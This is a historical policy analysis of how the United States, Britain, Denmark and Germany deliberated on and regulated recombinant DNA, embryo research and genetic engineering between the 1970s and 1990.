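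The moratorium lasted seven months. Chira wrote in *Red Tape and DNA*, a June 1978 Harvard Crimson report, that many Harvard professors bitterly resented it. Workers in one laboratory believed it had kept them from making a discovery that a Californian group made in the spring of 1977. But Wald thought the board had "exercised sober judgement", and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed.

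Berkeley, Emeryville, Princeton, Amherst and Waltham then adopted local rules, and Maryland and New York passed state laws. In November 1980 the Cambridge council reconvened its review board to study commercial manufacture, as McKibben reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (1980).

### Fourteen bills and no federal law

Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts held a hearing on genetic engineering in April 1975, two months after Asilomar. He complained that the scientists there "were making public policy" and doing so in private. Later that year he and two Republican co-sponsors introduced a bill to create a commission to study new biomedical research, including recombinant DNA. The Senate passed it in May 1976, but the House did not (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, 2017). Congress later created a presidential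 commission on medical ethics, in late 1978. It published a report on human genetic engineering in 1982 but had no power to regulate.

The NIH guidelines prompted more bills because they did not cover private laboratories. Spivak and colleagues counted 14 distinct bills between the publication of the guidelines in mid-1976 and the end of 1978. Fredrickson counted 12 in the Congress that sat in 1977 and 1978, and Distillations gives 16. The total depends on the period and on how reintroduced bills are counted. Proposed penalties ranged from a $1,000 fine to a $50,000 fine and prison. Two bills would have made researchers pay for any injury their work caused, even if they were not at fault.

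A committee of federal agencies concluded in March 1977 that no combination of existing laws covered all the research. The job safety law exempted state governments and their subdivisions and applied only to "recognized hazards". The new law on toxic chemicals exempted manufacture for scientific experiments. Kennedy introduced the administration's bill on 1 April 1977, then rewrote it to create a national commission made up mostly of non-scientists. That spring the Environmental Law Reporter's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977) predicted that a federal law would take shape "very soon".

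Kennedy's committee approved his bill in July, but the Senate leadership set it aside in October. The House bill passed two committees in March and April 1978. In June Chira's sources still expected a House floor vote, but neither chamber ever voted on either bill.

Much of the trouble came from a dispute over federal override, a clause that would stop cities and states from setting rules stricter than the federal ones. Harvard insisted on a strong override after its experience in Cambridge. It formed a lobbying group, Friends of DNA, with two other universities and hired a lobbyist. When an amendment weakened the clause in the House, Harvard withdrew its support for the bill until the sponsor, Paul Rogers, restored the stronger clause. Kennedy wanted cities to keep the right to set stricter rules, but Senate aides doubted that his bill could pass without some override. The universities seem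 to have preferred no law to Kennedy's bill, and he was losing interest in any version that could pass.

The override dispute doesn't fully explain the failure in the House, where the bill had the clause that Harvard wanted. Committee rivalry may have played some part. Four committees held long hearings in 1977, and a Senate commerce subcommittee opened its own in November, after Kennedy's bill had stalled. In the House, the committee chairman, Harley Staggers, asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement for Rogers's bill, and Rogers had to write another version to regain his support. These episodes show several legislators competing to handle the subject, but not that anyone killed a bill to protect a committee's jurisdiction.

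Scientists' opposition is better documented. Their organisations appealed strongly to Congress during 1977, and according to Distillations, their opposition led Kennedy to abandon his bill. Their argument also grew stronger over time. In February 1978 Berg wrote in a draft public letter that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. He never published it because by then he no longer needed to. But the evidence of lower risk can't have been decisive from the start, because Kennedy's committee approved its bill a month after the Falmouth workshop.

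Spivak and colleagues suggest other reasons: perhaps the ethical concerns weren't very serious, legislators didn't understand the science, or the benefits were already obvious, as when scientists used the technique to produce human insulin in 1978. But Genentech announced the insulin in September, when both bills had been stuck for months. Ignorance is also doubtful as a main cause, since one House subcommittee's hearings in 1977 fill 1,293 pages. Partisan deadlock is an even less likely cause, because all 14 sponsors were Democrats and their party held both chambers and, from January 1977, the White House.

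The bills probably failed because supporters of a law couldn't agree on whether it should override state and local rules, while the reasons for having one were getting weaker. The guidelines already covered most of the research, and companies were following them, so legislators had little to lose by letting the bills die. Congress has never passed a statute devoted to recombinant DNA research.

### Britain's binding rules

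Britain took longer than Cambridge, Massachusetts, to adopt binding rules, but its rules covered the whole country. Within weeks of the Berg letter, officials appointed a working party under the botanist Lord Ashby that included the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner, later one of the dominant figures at Asilomar. The Ashby report of January 1975 recommended that the research continue with precautions. A second working party, under the microbiologist Sir Robert Williams, reported in August 1976 and proposed a code of practice, a central body to advise on individual experiments, and legal backing for both.

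That body, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, began work around the start of 1977. Its members included trade union nominees and public representatives as well as scientists, a range the American advisory committee did not match until it was expanded at the end of 1978. At first laboratories submitted their plans voluntarily. From 1 August 1978 regulations required anyone planning genetic manipulation to notify the group and the Health and Safety Executive, the government's workplace safety regulator. Failing to do so was a criminal offence for both companies and universities.

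This took four years from the alarm date. It needed no new Act because Parliament had just passed the Health and Safety at Work Act, which let ministers make regulations on almost any danger at work. The Act received royal assent on 31 July 1974, five days after the Berg letter appeared in *Science*. American officials had no equally broad law. In May 1978 Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson asked Califano to apply the guidelines to everybody under an old power to control communicable diseases, but his department's lawyers had advised that this might exceed his authority.

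According to Fredrickson, the Americans wrote a detailed code, while the British set minimum rules and let practice develop case by case. The British method was probably easier to relax, since advisers could change their judgement of an experiment without rewriting a national document. Denmark and Germany later passed statutes specifically on genetic engineering.

### Prudent restraint or a decision taken by experts

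LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, defends the process in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Scientists raised the alarm before anybody was hurt, when nobody could estimate the danger. The rules came quickly, and the committee met in public and relaxed them as evidence accumulated. Walters puts the total delay to research at two or three years at most. Watson drew the opposite lesson from the lack of harm and wrote in 1977 that the affair was "hopelessly overblown", but he was relying on evidence that scientists did not have in 1974.

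Critics objected mainly that scientists had made the decisions. At Asilomar the law professor Alexander Capron told the scientists that weighing risks against benefits was "a social decision" and that they were not competent to make it. The scientists' careers depended on the research resuming. Baltimore told them at the start that they would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of humans. The first public hearing on the guidelines came a year after Asilomar, and the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, complained that the four months between that hearing and publication were too short for proper public input.

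The ordinary residents on the Cambridge board learned a technical subject in less than five months, which makes it hard to argue that the public could not have taken part earlier. But they accepted the experts' rules with modest additions, so earlier public involvement might not have changed the safety rules much. The board's remit was public health, and neither it nor anyone at Asilomar had a mandate to decide whether society wanted genetic engineering at all. No legislature in the United States voted on that question in these years.

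Grace (2015) wrote *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. She compared the affair with efforts to prepare for those risks. She found it similar in that the threat was fairly new, the predictions were complicated, and there was little chance to learn safely from mistakes. It differed in that many eminent scientists shared the concern and the experiments were already possible. She found no sign that anyone at Asilomar was preparing for dangers fifteen or more years away.

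Grace considers Asilomar a mixed success. The moratorium held, researchers followed the guidelines, and laboratory safety improved generally. But the conference probably averted no disaster, because the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Whether the rules would have worked against a real danger is unclear. Grace imagines an organism escaping about once a month and precautions that halve the chance. If the organism causes a stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm, but if it could destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month. She also doubts that the scientists would have stopped a large part of their field on moderate evidence of danger, since they wanted to continue their work and avoid outside regulation. She acknowledges that this is partly guesswork, and some of her evidence comes from interviews with Berg and Baltimore, who had reason to think well of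 the conference.

Grace attributes much of the compliance to the field's small size and to support from funding bodies. She also cites fear of lawsuits and legislation, so Congress may have influenced the outcome without passing a law. Most of the money for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s was federal, so NIH could reach nearly everyone important in the field by attaching a condition to its grants. By 1995 industry was spending $18.6 billion a year on health research and the federal government $13.4 billion, according to Walters's foreword, so the same condition would have covered a much smaller share of the work.

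## Embryo research in Britain, 1978 to 1991

The Health and Safety at Work Act had let British ministers regulate genetic manipulation in 1978, but it gave them no such power over human embryos. The law had never had to cover embryos outside the womb, so binding rules on embryo research needed a statute. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990, just over twelve years after the birth of Louise Brown.

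Louise Brown, born in July 1978, was the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory and place the embryo in the womb. The physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe developed the technique without a grant from the Medical Research Council (MRC), the main public funder of British medical research. The council turned them down in 1971 (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011, *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*). Critics had attacked IVF for years before the birth, so the alarm may have begun earlier, and twelve years is a minimum for the time Britain took to deliberate and legislate.

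IVF often produced more embryos than doctors needed to transfer, and scientists wanted to study the spare ones. Ministers took four years to appoint an official inquiry. Peter Braude, who did embryo research in the 1980s, later said that governments appoint a commission when they don't know what to do. He was speaking at a 2023 conference of the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of the campaign for such research. The inquiry also gave ministers a reason to wait. In June 1984 an MP asked for urgent legislation to license embryo laboratories, and the health minister, Kenneth Clarke, replied that the government would decide once it had the inquiry's report. The exchange is in Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament.

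### How the Warnock committee worked

The government appointed the committee in July 1982, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Six of its sixteen members were doctors and one, Anne McLaren, was a developmental biologist. The others included lawyers, social workers, a theologian and the chairman of a health authority. The committee's remit covered sperm and egg donation, frozen embryos and surrogacy as well as embryo research.

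Nearly 300 organisations and specialists sent evidence, 21 of them also gave it in person, and members of the public sent 695 letters and submissions. The organisations ranged from the MRC and the Catholic bishops to the Trades Union Congress and the Science Fiction Foundation. It is hard to tell how much any of this influenced the committee, which never published the evidence. Hammond-Browning studied the organisations' submissions at the House of Commons Library in 2005, but when she returned in 2014 the library had mislaid most of them, and she never found the public's letters (*Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, 2015).

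Her conclusion that the committee took a utilitarian approach, weighing the benefits of research against its drawbacks, is only partly correct. Members wrote in their foreword that no such calculation could settle whether a procedure was right, and that they had to take the strong feelings in the evidence seriously.

Warnock signed the *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Department of Health & Social Security, 1984) on 26 June 1984, and the government published it in July. The committee made 64 recommendations. It described as "by far the most urgent" its proposal for a statutory authority, with a lay chairman, to license both fertility treatment and embryo research. But the members also saw "real dangers in the law intervening too fast" where the public had not reached a consensus, so a minister could quote them in favour of either speed or delay.

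Members of the Warnock Committee disagreed about research. Three wanted to forbid all experiments, because an embryo could develop into a person. They predicted that doctors would start to collect more eggs than their patients needed, and that scientists would press for a later time limit. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but opposed creating embryos for the purpose. The committee therefore supported allowing some research by 13 to 3, but supported allowing it on specially created embryos by only 9 to 7.

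### The 14-day limit

The committee asked how people ought to treat an embryo. It declined to say when a human life or a person begins, because it thought the answer mixed facts with moral judgements. Members agreed that an embryo deserved some legal protection, though less than a child, and most concluded that research could continue under licence up to a certain age. They admitted that they could not derive that age from biology, since development is continuous and each stage depends on the one before. They still wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety, and witnesses had proposed several.

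| Proposed end of research | Days after fertilisation | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo begins to implant in the womb | about 6 | some of the groups that gave evidence |
| Implantation is complete | 11 to 13 | MRC, Royal College of Physicians |
| Fixed limit | 14 | British Medical Association |
| Nervous system begins to develop | 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| Neural tube begins to close | 22 to 23, less a few days for safety | people who thought only the capacity for pain mattered |

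According to Cavaliere's *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (2017), McLaren proposed the biological marker that the committee adopted. This was the primitive streak, a heap of cells that appears at one end of the embryo on day 14 or 15. Until then an embryo can still split into identical twins, so arguably no single individual exists yet. The committee set the limit at 14 days, not counting any time the embryo spent frozen, and recommended making research beyond it a crime.

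People on both sides called the limit arbitrary, since nothing of moral importance seems to separate an embryo of 13 days from one of 15. Opponents of research concluded that Parliament should ban it, and some supporters concluded that scientists should be free to continue for as long as they could keep embryos alive. Both sides also complained that the committee had avoided the main question, whether an embryo is a person. Cavaliere replies that the committee's job was to find a compromise that would keep the public's trust, and that it never tried to produce a consistent moral theory.

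The limit also had no practical effect on scientists for more than thirty years, which probably helps to explain why they defended it so readily. They could not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for much more than a week until 2016, when two teams reached 12 or 13 days.

### Powell's bill

Most of the peers who spoke about the report on 31 October 1984 opposed embryo research, as did most of the MPs who spoke on 23 November. On 5 December Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill. The bill would have made it a crime to create or possess a human embryo except to help a named woman have a child. Powell told the Commons that the committee's proposals had given him "a sense of revulsion and repugnance". He also objected to letting a body of experts decide, case by case, what he thought Parliament should decide.

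On 15 February 1985 his supporters presented a petition with 2 million signatures, collected in less than two months, according to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985). MPs then approved the bill in principle by 238 votes to 66.

Powell's was a private member's bill, which a backbencher introduces and which normally gets only a few Fridays of debate. At a later stage, on 3 May, its opponents made long speeches to prevent a vote, and on 7 June an attempt to get it extra time failed. MPs presented petitions against it that day with 4,065 signatures. Opponents had stopped the bill by delaying it, and nobody could be sure that research would survive another vote.

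### Licensing without a law

The hostile debates of autumn 1984 alarmed scientists. Joan Box, an MRC official, reported in a memo on 6 November that the Social Services Secretary, Norman Fowler, was worried about calls for a moratorium and might ask for voluntary regulation. A week later, senior figures from the MRC and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists agreed to recommend an interim licensing body, which became the Voluntary Licensing Authority. Theodosiou and Johnson date its start to March 1985. However, newspapers had announced it in January, and Braude remembers its first meeting taking place just before Powell's bill.

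The authority, under Dame Mary Donaldson, inspected centres and issued licences. It had no legal powers, so a scientist who ignored it committed no offence. The MRC could presumably have withheld grants, as the NIH did in the United States, but Edwards and Steptoe had done their pioneering work without MRC money, so that threat would not have deterred everyone. The authority also lacked the independence the Warnock committee wanted, because one of its two founders was funding embryo research.

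The voluntary authority that licensed embryo research became the Interim Licensing Authority in December 1988, a name that presumably reminded ministers that they had not yet legislated. In April 1990 the health minister Virginia Bottomley told MPs that the government knew of no embryo research in Britain without the authority's prior approval (Hansard 1990). This is fairly good evidence that the system worked, since most scientists in the field published their results, though a body that relied on cooperation would have had trouble finding anyone who hid their work. The voluntary system may have slowed the statute by making it less urgent, as the voluntary committee on drug safety probably did after thalidomide. But it also helped the bill, because Bottomley could point to five years of licensing when she asked MPs to trust a permanent regulator.

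### From 66 votes to 364

Braude and two Cambridge colleagues, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt, began writing to MPs and newspapers in late 1984. They had just started a five-year research programme, and Powell's bill would have stopped much of it. In November 1985 the wider group of doctors, scientists and MPs around them founded Progress, which campaigned for embryo research with the support of several disability charities.

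The best argument for embryo research concerned inherited disease. In preimplantation genetic diagnosis, doctors remove one or more cells from an embryo a few days after fertilisation, test them, and transfer the embryo only if it seems free of the disease. A couple at risk of passing on the disease could then avoid a late abortion. In April 1985 pollsters found that support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when they asked people to suppose that the research would help eliminate genetic diseases. By January 1988, a briefing for all MPs from the campaign group Progress had five lines on IVF treatment and 28 on preventing handicap.

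The argument also divided supporters of Powell's bill. Powell approved of testing embryos before transfer and insisted that his bill allowed it. The chairman of the Association of Lawyers for the Defence of the Unborn then withdrew his support, because doctors would destroy the embryos that failed the test.

When the campaign started, preimplantation genetic diagnosis existed only in animals. In the paragraphs she drafted for the Warnock committee, McLaren put it a considerable time away, and in an article submitted in July 1984 she called it a last resort. By March 1985 she wrote in *Nature* that it was almost within reach. Theodosiou and Johnson think politics explains the change. Powell and his allies kept challenging scientists to name the research that a ban would prevent, and from late 1986 scientists held meetings and began experiments to develop the test. The dates fit this explanation,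 and McLaren's view changed faster than the science did. But Johnson was one of the original campaigners, and a new method of copying tiny amounts of DNA, published in December 1985, may have mattered more than he and Theodosiou allow.

On 18 April 1990, five days before the decisive Commons vote, Robert Winston's team at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancy after testing embryos for sex. They had taken a single cell from each embryo and looked for DNA from the Y chromosome, so that couples who risked passing on a disease that affects boys could have girls. The next day, opponents pointed out in a parliamentary motion that the bill would permit such tests as treatment even if MPs banned research (Winterton, 1990, in *Human Fertilisation And Embryology Bill*). That was a fair reading of the bill, but it didn't answer the claim that doctors needed research to develop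 the tests.

On 23 April, MPs voted without instructions from their parties. They rejected an amendment against research by 364 to 193 and then kept the research clause by 362 to 189. The House of Lords had already backed research by 234 to 80 in February, ten weeks before Winston's team made its announcement. The announcement may have won some votes, though Winston believed that it had decisively altered opinion in Parliament.

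The figures also suggest that fewer MPs changed their minds than the two results imply. Votes against research fell only from 238 to 193, while votes for it rose from 66 to 364. The 1985 vote was held on a Friday, when many MPs are away in their constituencies, and fewer than half took part. Most of the increase in support must have come from MPs who had not voted in 1985, including those first elected in 1987. Hammond-Browning, following the sociologist Michael Mulkay, credits the reversal to scientists who presented a united front while their religious opponents split. That could explain why so many MPs who had not voted before supported research, but it doesn't show that the Commons of 1985 was as hostile to research as the vote suggested.

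### Why the bill took more than five years

The government introduced its bill in November 1989, five years and four months after it published the Warnock report. A shortage of parliamentary time does not explain the delay well. In July 1985, within a year of the report, Parliament passed an Act against commercial surrogacy agencies, as the committee had also recommended. That was a short bill on a popular cause. A full bill was a bigger commitment, because MPs were likely to use it to reopen the law on abortion. They did so on 24 April 1990, in a debate that included ten votes and fills almost 80,000 words of Hansard's *New clause 4* (1990). The prospect of such a debate gave ministers a reason to put the bill off, more because of its subject than because of the time it would take.

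There is better evidence that governments wanted to avoid a question of conscience that split their own party. Clarke told MPs in February 1985 that he was "not too sure about the timetable for a Bill". In December 1986 the government opened a consultation on a licensing authority. The options included the committee's scheme, which 70% of the responses supported. A White Paper, a statement of proposed legislation, followed in November 1987. Both Houses then held non-binding debates, and two more years passed. The government still took no side in 1990, when Bottomley said that she had tried to be neutral as a minister and would vote for research as an MP.

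Powell's near-success gave ministers who favoured research another motive for delay, because a government bill in 1985 or 1986 might well have ended in a ban. Clarke had used arguments for research in the debate on Powell's bill, including the point that most fertilised embryos never implant, so he had reason to prefer a later vote. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, since no minister was likely to admit to it.

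Defenders of the slow pace say that the country needed the time to decide. Bottomley told the Commons that history would justify the years of debate, and Baroness Hooper made a similar argument in 2007, when Parliament was revising the Act. The delay helped supporters of research, who gained a campaign, a working licensing system and a medical success, but nobody had planned it for that purpose. Someone who agreed with Powell could fairly reply that the Commons had given its view in 1985, and that the government had waited until MPs gave a different one.

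Avoidance seems the best explanation for the delay, and the 1985 vote gave the government a strong reason to keep avoiding the subject. Persuasion explains the result of the 1990 vote better than its date.

### Four years of deliberation in twelve

The Act, which received royal assent in November 1990, made it a crime to create or use an embryo outside the body without a licence, and put the 14-day limit into law. It allowed research only for certain purposes. The Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, a campaign group's account, lists these as congenital disease, contraception and infertility. The Act took full effect in August 1991, thirteen years and one month after Louise Brown's birth, when the new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, began work. The Act easily meets the five-year test for settled law, because its basic scheme was not thoroughly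 revised until 2008, although it was extended to stem cell research in 2001.

| Period | What officials and Parliament were doing | Months |
|---|---|---|
| July 1978 to July 1982 | no official inquiry | 48 |
| July 1982 to July 1984 | Warnock committee | 24 |
| July 1984 to December 1986 | debates on the report and Powell's bill, no government proposal | 29 |
| December 1986 to November 1987 | consultation and White Paper | 11 |
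| November 1987 to November 1989 | debates without a binding vote, no bill | 24 |
| November 1989 to November 1990 | government bill in Parliament | 12 |

The committee, the consultation and the bill took 47 months, just under four of the twelve years. Powell's bill, which Parliament debated seriously, adds six months, for a total of nearly four and a half years. The government waited for the remaining eight years or so.

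Some of the delay was useful. A committee appointed in 1979 would probably have reported before the first births from a donated egg (1983) and a frozen embryo (1984), and might have had little to say about either. The years from 1984 to 1986 gave the voluntary authority time to show that licensing could work. The two years after the White Paper are the hardest to defend, because by then the government had consulted the public and published its scheme, and the voluntary authority had been running a similar one since 1985.

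## Genetic engineering in Denmark and Germany, 1984 to 1993

In 1987 the new Danish Board of Technology held its first consensus conference, a meeting at which a small panel of lay people questions experts and writes a joint report. The subject was genetic engineering, on which the Danish parliament had legislated the year before. Denmark went on to hold these conferences regularly. The Cambridge review board had also been a group of ordinary people who studied a technology, recombinant DNA, and reached a verdict. Britain convened no such group on embryo research, though the public could write to the Warnock committee, sign petitions or lobby MPs.

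West Germany deliberated before it legislated, and left the deliberation mostly to experts. Its parliament, the Bundestag, set up an inquiry of legislators and specialists in 1984, but the country still had no general statute on genetic engineering when a court stopped work on an insulin factory in November 1989. The Genetic Engineering Act followed in June 1990.

In both countries, drug companies wanted to grow altered microbes in large tanks to make hormones such as insulin, and researchers were preparing to release altered organisms outdoors. The safety rules of the 1970s dealt mainly with laboratories. West Germany's 1978 guidelines, which followed the American ones, were binding only for federally funded research.

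### Denmark's law of 1986

Denmark's parliament passed the Law on Gene Technology and Environment in the summer of 1986. The law banned the release of genetically engineered organisms unless the environment minister approved it "in special cases". Companies also needed the minister's approval to discard waste water containing such organisms, so the law in effect treated them like heavily polluting industries. It did not regulate research and development. *Danes Ban Genetic Release*, a news report in The Scientist that year, described the law as unique because it was an Act of Parliament. Britain's binding rules of 1978, by contrast, were regulations made by ministers.

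Jesper Toft of NOAH, an influential environmental group, told the magazine that he was happy about the law but that nobody yet knew how effective it would be. Ten years later Toft (1996), in *Denmark*, called the law a virtual ban and explained it as a response to heated public debate in the mid-1980s. (This is presumably the same Toft, whose group had welcomed the law.) According to him, parliament paid for a public information campaign from 1987 to 1990 because legislation alone could not establish public trust.

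Denmark reached a binding rule twelve years after the Berg letter of July 1974 and perhaps two years after the debate that Toft describes. The last stage was probably quick because a ban with exceptions is easy to write. Members of parliament did not have to agree on how dangerous any organism was, since they left that to the minister.

### How a consensus conference works

Parliament set up the Board of Technology in 1986 as a temporary body, and made it permanent in 1995. Its job was to assess new technologies and to encourage public debate about them. The Board borrowed the consensus conference from American medicine, where panels of specialists met to agree on the best treatment for a disease, and replaced the specialists with lay people. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, and Richard Sclove, an American advocate of the method writing for the Context Institute, describe much the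 same procedure:

1. The Board chooses a topic and appoints a planning committee of six to eight professionals who know different sides of it.
2. It advertises in newspapers for volunteers, who write a letter about their background and their reasons for applying. From these it picks about 15 people who roughly reflect the Danish population and have no special knowledge of the topic or stake in it.
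3. The panel members study a background paper, often the work of a science journalist, which the planning committee has approved. They draft the questions they want answered. Perko (2025), in *The Danish Consensus Conference*, counts two preparatory weekends.
4. They choose experts from a list that the planning committee has drawn up. The experts write short answers in everyday language.
5. At a public conference of three or four days the experts answer questions in person. The panel then withdraws, writes a report that all its members can accept, and presents it to the press.
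6. The Board sends the report to members of parliament and others with an interest in the subject.

According to Sclove, the whole process took about six months, while the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, needed about two years to publish a report. The panel members spent two weekends and a few days on it, much less time than the Cambridge residents gave.

The cost was modest. Heierbacher, in *The Danish Board of Technology*, puts the Board's annual subsidy in the early 2000s at about 13 million kroner ($1.7 million). The Board spent a third of this on assessing technologies and ran six or seven projects a year, which works out to about 670,000 kroner (just under $90,000) per project. A consensus conference probably cost more than average because it involved a public event lasting several days.

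The panels also had a wider remit than the Cambridge board. In 1992 a panel on the genetic manipulation of animals judged the technology by its purpose, deciding that it would be "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets but ethical to use the same methods to develop a treatment for cancer.

### Whether the conferences changed law or funding

The best evidence of influence comes from the first conference, in 1987. After its panel reported on gene technology in industry and agriculture, parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a research programme on the technology. Supporters also cite a 1989 conference on food irradiation, the use of radiation to kill germs in food, after which parliament declined to allow the process for much beyond dried spices. Sclove writes that the 1992 panel on animals influenced later legislation. In 2007 the sociologist Anthony Giddens made the broader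 claim that the Danish parliament routinely discussed the panels' findings.

All of this evidence shows only that each decision followed a conference whose panel would have liked it. A parliament that had passed a virtual ban on releases in 1986 might well have refused to pay for engineered animals anyway, and a cautious one might have restricted irradiation without advice from a lay panel. Heierbacher reports that parliament banned blood tests as a condition of employment in 1992, partly because of a consensus conference, but she doesn't name the law, and the main Danish Act on employers' use of health information dates from 1996. Showing that a panel caused a decision would take evidence from the people who voted.

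In a survey that Heierbacher cites without naming the study, 75% of members of parliament knew about consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. But only 13% of the members who knew about the conferences, or about one in ten of all members, thought that they sometimes led to parliamentary discussions, debates or initiatives such as laws. This share is low given that a discussion alone would have counted. Members may underrate advice that reached them through newspapers or colleagues, and politicians have little reason to credit fifteen strangers with an idea.

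Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, also surveyed and interviewed Danish members of parliament, and may be Heierbacher's source. He concluded that such participation should support elected bodies' own assessment of technology, not replace it, and that it is more likely to work where civil society is strong. Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, found it very hard to identify recommendations that had gone directly into public policy.

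Timing was part of the problem. According to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*, members of parliament could in principle ask for a conference several months before they had to deal with an issue, but Heierbacher writes that the Board's reports often reached parliament years too early or a few months after it had decided. The first conference, in 1987, came a year after the law, though Marris and Joly point out that genetic technologies were still at an early stage. The panel's advice on products that hardly existed could still affect research funding, which is perhaps why the clearest result was a funding decision.

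Blok noticed a further weakness of the format at a May 2003 conference on the use of economics in environmental policy. Lay people can judge only the disagreements they hear, so a lot depends on which experts the planning committee chooses. He found that the economists defended themselves poorly because they did not reflect on their own values, and that critics among the other experts helped to expose this. He relied on the documents, the public sessions and an interview with the organiser, since the panel deliberated in private and left no record.

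Horst and Irwin do not regard the lack of direct influence as a failure. They trace the conferences to a national ideal of common debate associated with the nineteenth-century priest and poet N.F.S. Grundtvig, and argue that the conferences are valuable mainly because they keep that ideal alive. This may well be true of Denmark, but it gives a country without such a tradition little reason to expect a panel to help its legislators decide anything.

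### The Board loses its public money

The Board was vulnerable even in Denmark. In his 2002 New Year speech the prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked state-appointed "arbiters of taste", and a few weeks later his government listed the Board among the bodies to close. The government was treating the Board as another group of experts, although it had been set up partly to give lay people a voice against experts. The Board survived with less money. Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, records more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, but when Horst and Irwin wrote, the latest was in 2005 and the Board had no plans for another.

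In November 2011 a different government agreed with the other parties to end the Board's grant, which was 10.5 million kroner that year according to the bill before the Folketing, the Danish parliament. The research minister, Morten Østergaard, told the Folketing's research committee in 2012 that all the parties had wanted to put the money into research and that nobody was criticising the Board's work. In a later reply to the Folketing, he ruled out a fixed grant for its successor because the closure was meant to save money. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology advisers, dates the abolition to 20 June 2012. The Board became a foundation that has to earn its own income.

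The minister may have been sincere about the quality of the work, but all the parties in parliament were willing to give up the Board for a tiny part of the national budget. That fits the survey better than it fits Giddens's account.

### The German inquiry commission

The Bundestag set up an inquiry commission on the "chances and risks of genetic engineering" at the end of June 1984. In a German inquiry commission, members of parliament and outside experts have equal votes. This one had nine members of parliament and eight experts, including biologists, a lawyer, a theologian, an industrial scientist and a trade unionist. The Bundestag asked it to recommend safety standards for industry and measures to promote research, and to report by the end of 1986.

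The commission delivered its report on 19 January 1987, according to a government paper for the Bundestag. Its central proposal was a statute with binding safety rules for genetic research facilities and production plants, to protect people, animals and the environment. It also wanted to add specialists in workplace, health and environmental protection to the committee that advised on biological safety, according to a later paper for the Bundestag. It recommended a five-year moratorium on releasing microorganisms engineered to carry foreign genes.

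The Greens, who had first won seats in the Bundestag in 1983, refused to support the report and attached a dissent. The majority had asked how industry could use genetic engineering safely, but the Greens thought the commission should first have asked whether the country needed it. The majority could reply that the Bundestag had told them to promote research as well as limit its dangers. The Greens' complaint resembles the one Capron made at Asilomar, but the Greens had seats on the inquiry.

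Federal elections took place six days after the commission reported, so a new Bundestag had to decide what to do with the commission's recommendations. In August 1987 the Green members Schmidt-Bott and Ebermann (1987), in *Sofortiges Moratorium für die Freisetzung genetisch veränderter Organismen in die Umwelt*, asked for an immediate moratorium on releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment, at least until the Bundestag had finished with the report. They feared that the government would decide matters before parliament did. One committee voted in December 1987 to reject a motion on releases, apparently this one. Another did so in June 1988, and a third did not take it up until November 1988.

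The government meanwhile held talks among its ministries and consulted scientists, industry and the federal states, discussing among other things whether the federal government or the states had the power to legislate on genetic engineering and enforce the rules. The only new legal measure in these years was an ordinance that took effect on 1 September 1988 and gave the public a say in licensing production plants. The Bundestag passed its resolution on the commission's report on 26 October 1989, according to a paper its research committee wrote for the Bundestag three years later. That was two years and nine months after the report and eleven days before the court in Kassel ruled.

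### The Hoechst plant and the Kassel ruling

Hoechst, one of the largest German chemical companies, wanted to make human insulin in Frankfurt with genetically altered bacteria. It planned a $40 million project in three stages: growing the bacteria, extracting proinsulin (the substance from which insulin is made), and producing the insulin. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* reported that Hoechst had just received permission for the second stage when the state administrator's office reversed its decision. Environmental groups had fought the plant and pointed out that no binding rules covered such factories. Hoechst's chairman, Wolfgang Hilger, called the setback "terrifying" and "ridiculous".

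On 6 November 1989 the higher administrative court of the state of Hesse, in Kassel, ruled for a group of citizens who had sued, and ordered Hoechst to stop building immediately. According to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*, the judges held that nobody could build or run a plant using genetic technology until parliament specifically allowed the technology.

In most legal systems a company may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, as long as it has the permits it needs. The Kassel court reversed this rule for genetic engineering, reasoning that the constitution obliges the state to protect life and health and that only the legislature could decide to accept such risks. Many German lawyers disagreed, because on the same reasoning a judge could stop almost any new technology that parliament had not yet discussed. In effect, the judges were demanding democratic authorization,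 meaning a decision by an accountable legislature, after public deliberation, to permit, limit or forbid a line of development.

The cabinet had already approved a bill on 12 July 1989, before the ruling. But the ruling gave industry a strong reason to want a statute soon, since any other company with a similar plant now had to expect a lawsuit. According to the government, nine committees of the Bundestag considered the bill, and the lead committee set up a special subcommittee. The government adopted the first five sets of detailed rules under the Act on 29 March 1990, nearly twelve weeks before the Act became law on 20 June.

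| Period | What officials and the Bundestag were doing | Months (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| June 1984 to January 1987 | inquiry commission | 31 |
| January 1987 to July 1989 | consultation and committee debates, no bill | 30 |
| July to November 1989 | bill drafted and awaiting debate | 4 |
| November 1989 to June 1990 | bill in the Bundestag after the ruling | 7½ |

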